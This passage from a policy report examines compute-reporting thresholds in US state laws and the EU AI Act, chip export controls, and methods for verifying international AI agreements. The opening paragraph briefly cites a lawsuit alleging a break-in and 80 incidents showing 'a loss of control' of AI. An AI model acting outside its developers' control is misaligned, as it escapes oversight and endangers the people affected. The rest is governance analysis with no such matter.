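The larger consequences come mostly from outside the pledges. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. US regulators can also treat a false promise to consumers as deception, as they have done with companies that broke their own privacy policies. They have to prove that the promise was false, which is much easier when a company has written "will" and given a date.

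## Reporting the computing power used to train AI

The amount of computing used in a training run is harder to dispute than whether a company kept a promise to test its models carefully, because it is a number. Engineers count it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and the total has been a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Developers can also estimate it in advance, so a government can ask about a large model before it exists. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have therefore set compute thresholds above which developers must provide information. These are all domestic laws, and no treaty requires a state to report the compute that it or its companies use.

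### What the laws ask for

The first American rule requiring developers to report computing power was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

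State legislators kept the order's threshold. The law firm McDermott points out in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the Illinois threshold matches it. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

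| Law | Threshold | What developers report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Training plans, security and test results, to the federal government | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful failure, under the Defense Production Act |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will; the compute used, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
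| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety incidents and regular risk summaries, to the state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | Registration and safety incidents | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for uncorrected registration details |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | Registration and safety incidents, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Same as New York |

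The state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. New York will require the largest developers to register names, addresses, owners and contacts, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same list. Neither list includes a compute figure, although both state agencies may ask for more information. A developer that puts its own total at 9 × 10²⁵ operations does not have to register, and the agency receives no number to check.

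Penalties for false reports in the United States are small. In New York and Illinois, a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, would owe $365,000 a year if it never corrected false registration details. California's penalty of up to $1 million covers false and misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025), but the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million (analysis for the California State Assembly). New York made the same tenfold cut in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

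In the inspection game from earlier, a larger penalty lowers the detection probability needed to deter a false statement. Suppose a false statement would save a company 10 million dollars or euros. With a penalty of 1 million, the detection probability would have to exceed 10/11, or 91 per cent, to deter the company. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so a detection probability of about 3 per cent would be enough. Regulators may impose much less than the maximum, and lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost in both places.

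The enforcement record is still short. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests asked about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. As with the late model cards, a missing document was the easiest breach to find. The Commission did not name the recipients.

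From 2027, California will publish anonymised totals of safety incidents, but these will not show whether any developer miscounted its compute. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing California's law, presents the law as a way for government to gather evidence for later rules. It adds that California still needs to build up the organisations that could assess what companies report.

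### Thirty thousand chips for three months

Whether anyone could check a compute figure depends on the physical scale of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose an advanced AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The run then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need about 97 days. If each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster needs roughly 40 megawatts. The same cluster would reach the European threshold in about ten days.

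A site large enough to train an advanced AI model is hard to hide because it needs a large building, cooling equipment and a heavy grid connection, all of which satellites or electricity companies can detect. Chip sales also leave records, because only a few companies make advanced chips. But outside observers cannot see what the chips are computing, and a cluster training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

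An outside estimate would therefore be rough. An analyst might know that the site had 30,000 chips running for 97 days, but not how efficiently they ran or how much of the time went to training. If each chip's useful speed was between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and training took between half and all of the time, the total was between about 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The analyst could be confident that the developer had crossed the European threshold but could not tell whether it had crossed the American one. American seismologists had the same problem in the 1980s with Soviet tests close to 150 kilotons.

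Larger sites leave less time to detect a run. A one-gigawatt data centre would hold about 750,000 of the same chips, and if a single run could use them all, that run would pass 10²⁶ operations in under four days. Satellites would have spotted the building long before, but outsiders would have had little time to notice the run. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

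### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several places, so monitors who looked only for very large buildings could miss a lot. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain, where monitors could start counting them. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. A more technical method would have each chip prove its rough location by how quickly it answered signals from servers around the world. This would reveal less about the host, but it would only work if nobody could extract a secret key from the chip.

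American export controls already test how well a government can track chips that it has some legal power over. They show what monitoring can achieve when the buyer doesn't cooperate, but they aren't evidence about compliance with a pledge, because China has made no promise to follow them.

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chip designers responded with products that fell just below the performance limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them there.

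A rule that took effect in November 2026 is meant to close that route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and a little over a year to perform 10²⁵. The limit is far stricter than any reporting threshold, which leaves officials some margin for error.

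The new US rule on remote access to computing power relies on paperwork and doesn't measure what the chips do. Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that some US senators want the Commerce Department to track the chips themselves, and that China called the rule "economic coercion".

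The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre operator, shows how slowly the present system works. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had passed Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Officials asked Nvidia for sales records, visited a site and interviewed people, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the department blacklisted the company in late November 2026.

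Better tracking might have shortened the investigation, but missing facts did not cause all of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted the blacklisting for months. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Prosecutors have also brought smuggling cases, including one in December 2025 against two men over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips*. At perhaps $30,000 a chip, that is around 5,000 chips, enough to reach the European threshold in about two months. Such cases show that chips can be smuggled in useful numbers, but not how many have been, because they leave out smuggling that went undetected.

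Over the same period the legal trade was much bigger. HeadTopics reports that, according to licensing data released by a congressional committee, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Those licences would be far more useful than the smuggling cases for estimating China's total computing power, but less useful for detecting a secret project, where missing chips would matter.

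### Checking what the chips compute

Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), monitors also have to confirm that developers have described their declared work accurately and that they aren't doing other work, in known data centres or elsewhere. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller research would be exempt.

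Scher and Thiergart discuss "compute accounting" for work in known data centres, as do Baker and colleagues. The method resembles the IAEA's audits of nuclear material. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Monitors rerun samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and check the results against the register. They also add up the computing that the declared work needed. The operator passes if the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

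The accounts have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, or 9 million chip-days over a 90-day quarter, and monitors can explain 95 per cent of them. The missing 450,000 chip-days could hold 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the accounts would be accurate enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 10²⁵. Large plutonium plants have the same problem, because a small percentage error there can be larger than the amount monitors need to detect.

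Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but security against a determined state is unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs new devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest versions |
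| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and trusted computers rerun samples | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
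| National intelligence | Each state uses its own sources | Already exists; hard for third parties to check |

Only national intelligence clearly works without the host's permission. The technical layers could give the most precise answers but are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent them until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were most optimistic about attaching a secure processor to existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years, and about limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. With slow links, the groups could still run models to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train one large model together.

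The layers that depend on people are simpler, and history gives some reason to trust them. Insiders revealed much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme. These layers work much better when more people know about a violation. If 200 employees know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With 20 employees, it is about 18 per cent. AI agents could therefore weaken these layers as they take over engineering work, because a large project would need fewer people who might report a violation.

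Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn general aims into specific claims that each could check. It groups the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It, too, reports that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper is evidence that experts in both countries can discuss verification in the same terms, though neither government has committed to any of these approaches.

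### When a better monitor makes a deal harder

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute. It would prohibit only undeclared runs, so both could keep developing AI, and each would benefit from warning of what the other was building. An international secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

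He argues that better monitoring could make such a deal less likely. Even limited data from a data centre can reveal more than whether its owner is complying. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government that stores the reports can analyse them again years later with better software and learn more from them.

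The monitored government responds by releasing less data. This leaves more doubt about compliance, so the other side asks for more access, and politicians who dislike the agreement can cite the doubt to demand even more. Each demand makes the monitored government more worried about spying.

Coe and Vaynman's model supports at least the first step. Software that drew more military information from the same inspection could improve detection and still make a deal fail, by raising the watcher's prospects in a conflict too much.

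The argument applies most clearly to cooperative monitoring. Better analysis of satellite pictures or export data doesn't need the host's permission, so by Vaynman's reasoning it should make a deal easier. But it may also let a rival learn more from whatever the host releases, because Daley's worry is that sources can be combined. It is unclear which effect is larger for AI, because nobody has negotiated such an agreement.

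Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the host can verify what information leaves the building, and testing in advance how much the monitoring could leak. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but concedes that this is far from a system that could withstand a hostile state. He also recommends that experts from both sides test the tools together before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban.

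His agreement would also fail if one side expected its lead in AI to last. That side would gain nothing from giving its rival early warning, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.

### Keeping the rule while its purpose fails

Even if every developer obeyed the compute laws, the laws could miss the models they were written to catch, because training methods improve and the same ability needs fewer operations each year. If the requirement halved annually, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below the American threshold but be just as dangerous.

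Computing at the time of use causes a similar problem. The Illinois bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), but not the computing a model does to answer questions. Reasoning models can perform better by computing for longer on each question. Daley points out that this can add abilities without a new training run, and no threshold in these laws would count the extra computing.

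This is displacement without cheating, as when navies that could not build battleships built cruisers instead. Perfect metering of every chip would not prevent it, because the problem is what the law measures. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but it would then cover more developers whose models pose little risk. California's technology department reviews the definitions every year, and the legislature has to adopt any change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general change them directly, which would have been faster.

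Developers have little reason to cheat on the current laws, which don't limit what they can train above the threshold. That would change if governments used better monitoring to agree on a cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and verify compliance partly by tracking chips. If everyone else kept to such a cap, a single hidden training run could give a developer a large lead, so deterring cheating would require a higher chance of detection.

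False alarms would also become a practical problem, since most large data centres do ordinary commercial work. If monitors checked 1,000 sites a month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have to resolve 120 false alarms a year. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual computing patterns trigger inspections automatically, because governments rarely demand a formal inspection of a state with a powerful protector. This would spare governments the embarrassment of accusing each other, but inspectors would waste most of their time unless the error rate were very low.

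There is little sign yet that exposed violations encourage others to break the rules, and the state laws would make such an effect hard to observe. California and Illinois will publish only anonymised, combined figures on safety incidents, and Illinois will not start until 2029. Rivals will not be able to tell which companies had incidents, so they cannot shame or copy them. By Kaplow's reasoning, a clean record will also not reassure anyone until there are checks that would probably have found a problem. The Illinois audits may eventually provide such checks, because auditors will see unredacted documents and companies will have to publish a version of the audit report.

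### Uranium, silos and fermenters

People who propose compute limits often compare chips with bomb material. Few companies can make advanced chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium, and large projects are hard to carry out without these materials. Inspectors can count both, and records of their use can reveal discrepancies. Iraq's undeclared uranium also supports tracking chips from the factory onward.

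The comparison with nuclear material is weaker when it comes to setting a threshold. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used a figure of 8 kilograms for decades. The number of operations needed to train a dangerous model is not fixed, and it falls as methods improve. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a chip keeps no record of past work unless someone has built in a log. If inspectors find a secret store of plutonium, its owner can give it up, but removing the chips after a training run does nothing about copies of the finished model.

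Data centres resemble missile silos in that they are large, stay in one place and take long enough to build that satellites will notice. States that rely on outside monitoring could adopt the old arms control rule against interfering with it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses among the 33 treaties they studied, all in treaties between two countries, and recommend one for a wider AI treaty. But unlike a silo, which has one purpose, a data centre has thousands of customers. Its location reveals little about how it is used, just as a silo's location doesn't reveal how many warheads are on the missile.

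Daley places data centres between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. That seems about right, because outsiders can find data-centre equipment much more easily than a fermenter but have almost as much trouble judging what the equipment is for.

Inspectors would also need the expertise to judge the reported computing power, and cheap sensors would not remove the expense of hiring them or updating their procedures. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They expect AI inspectors to need new procedures every time capabilities shift, on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas procedures under the Chemical Weapons Convention have needed little change since 1997.
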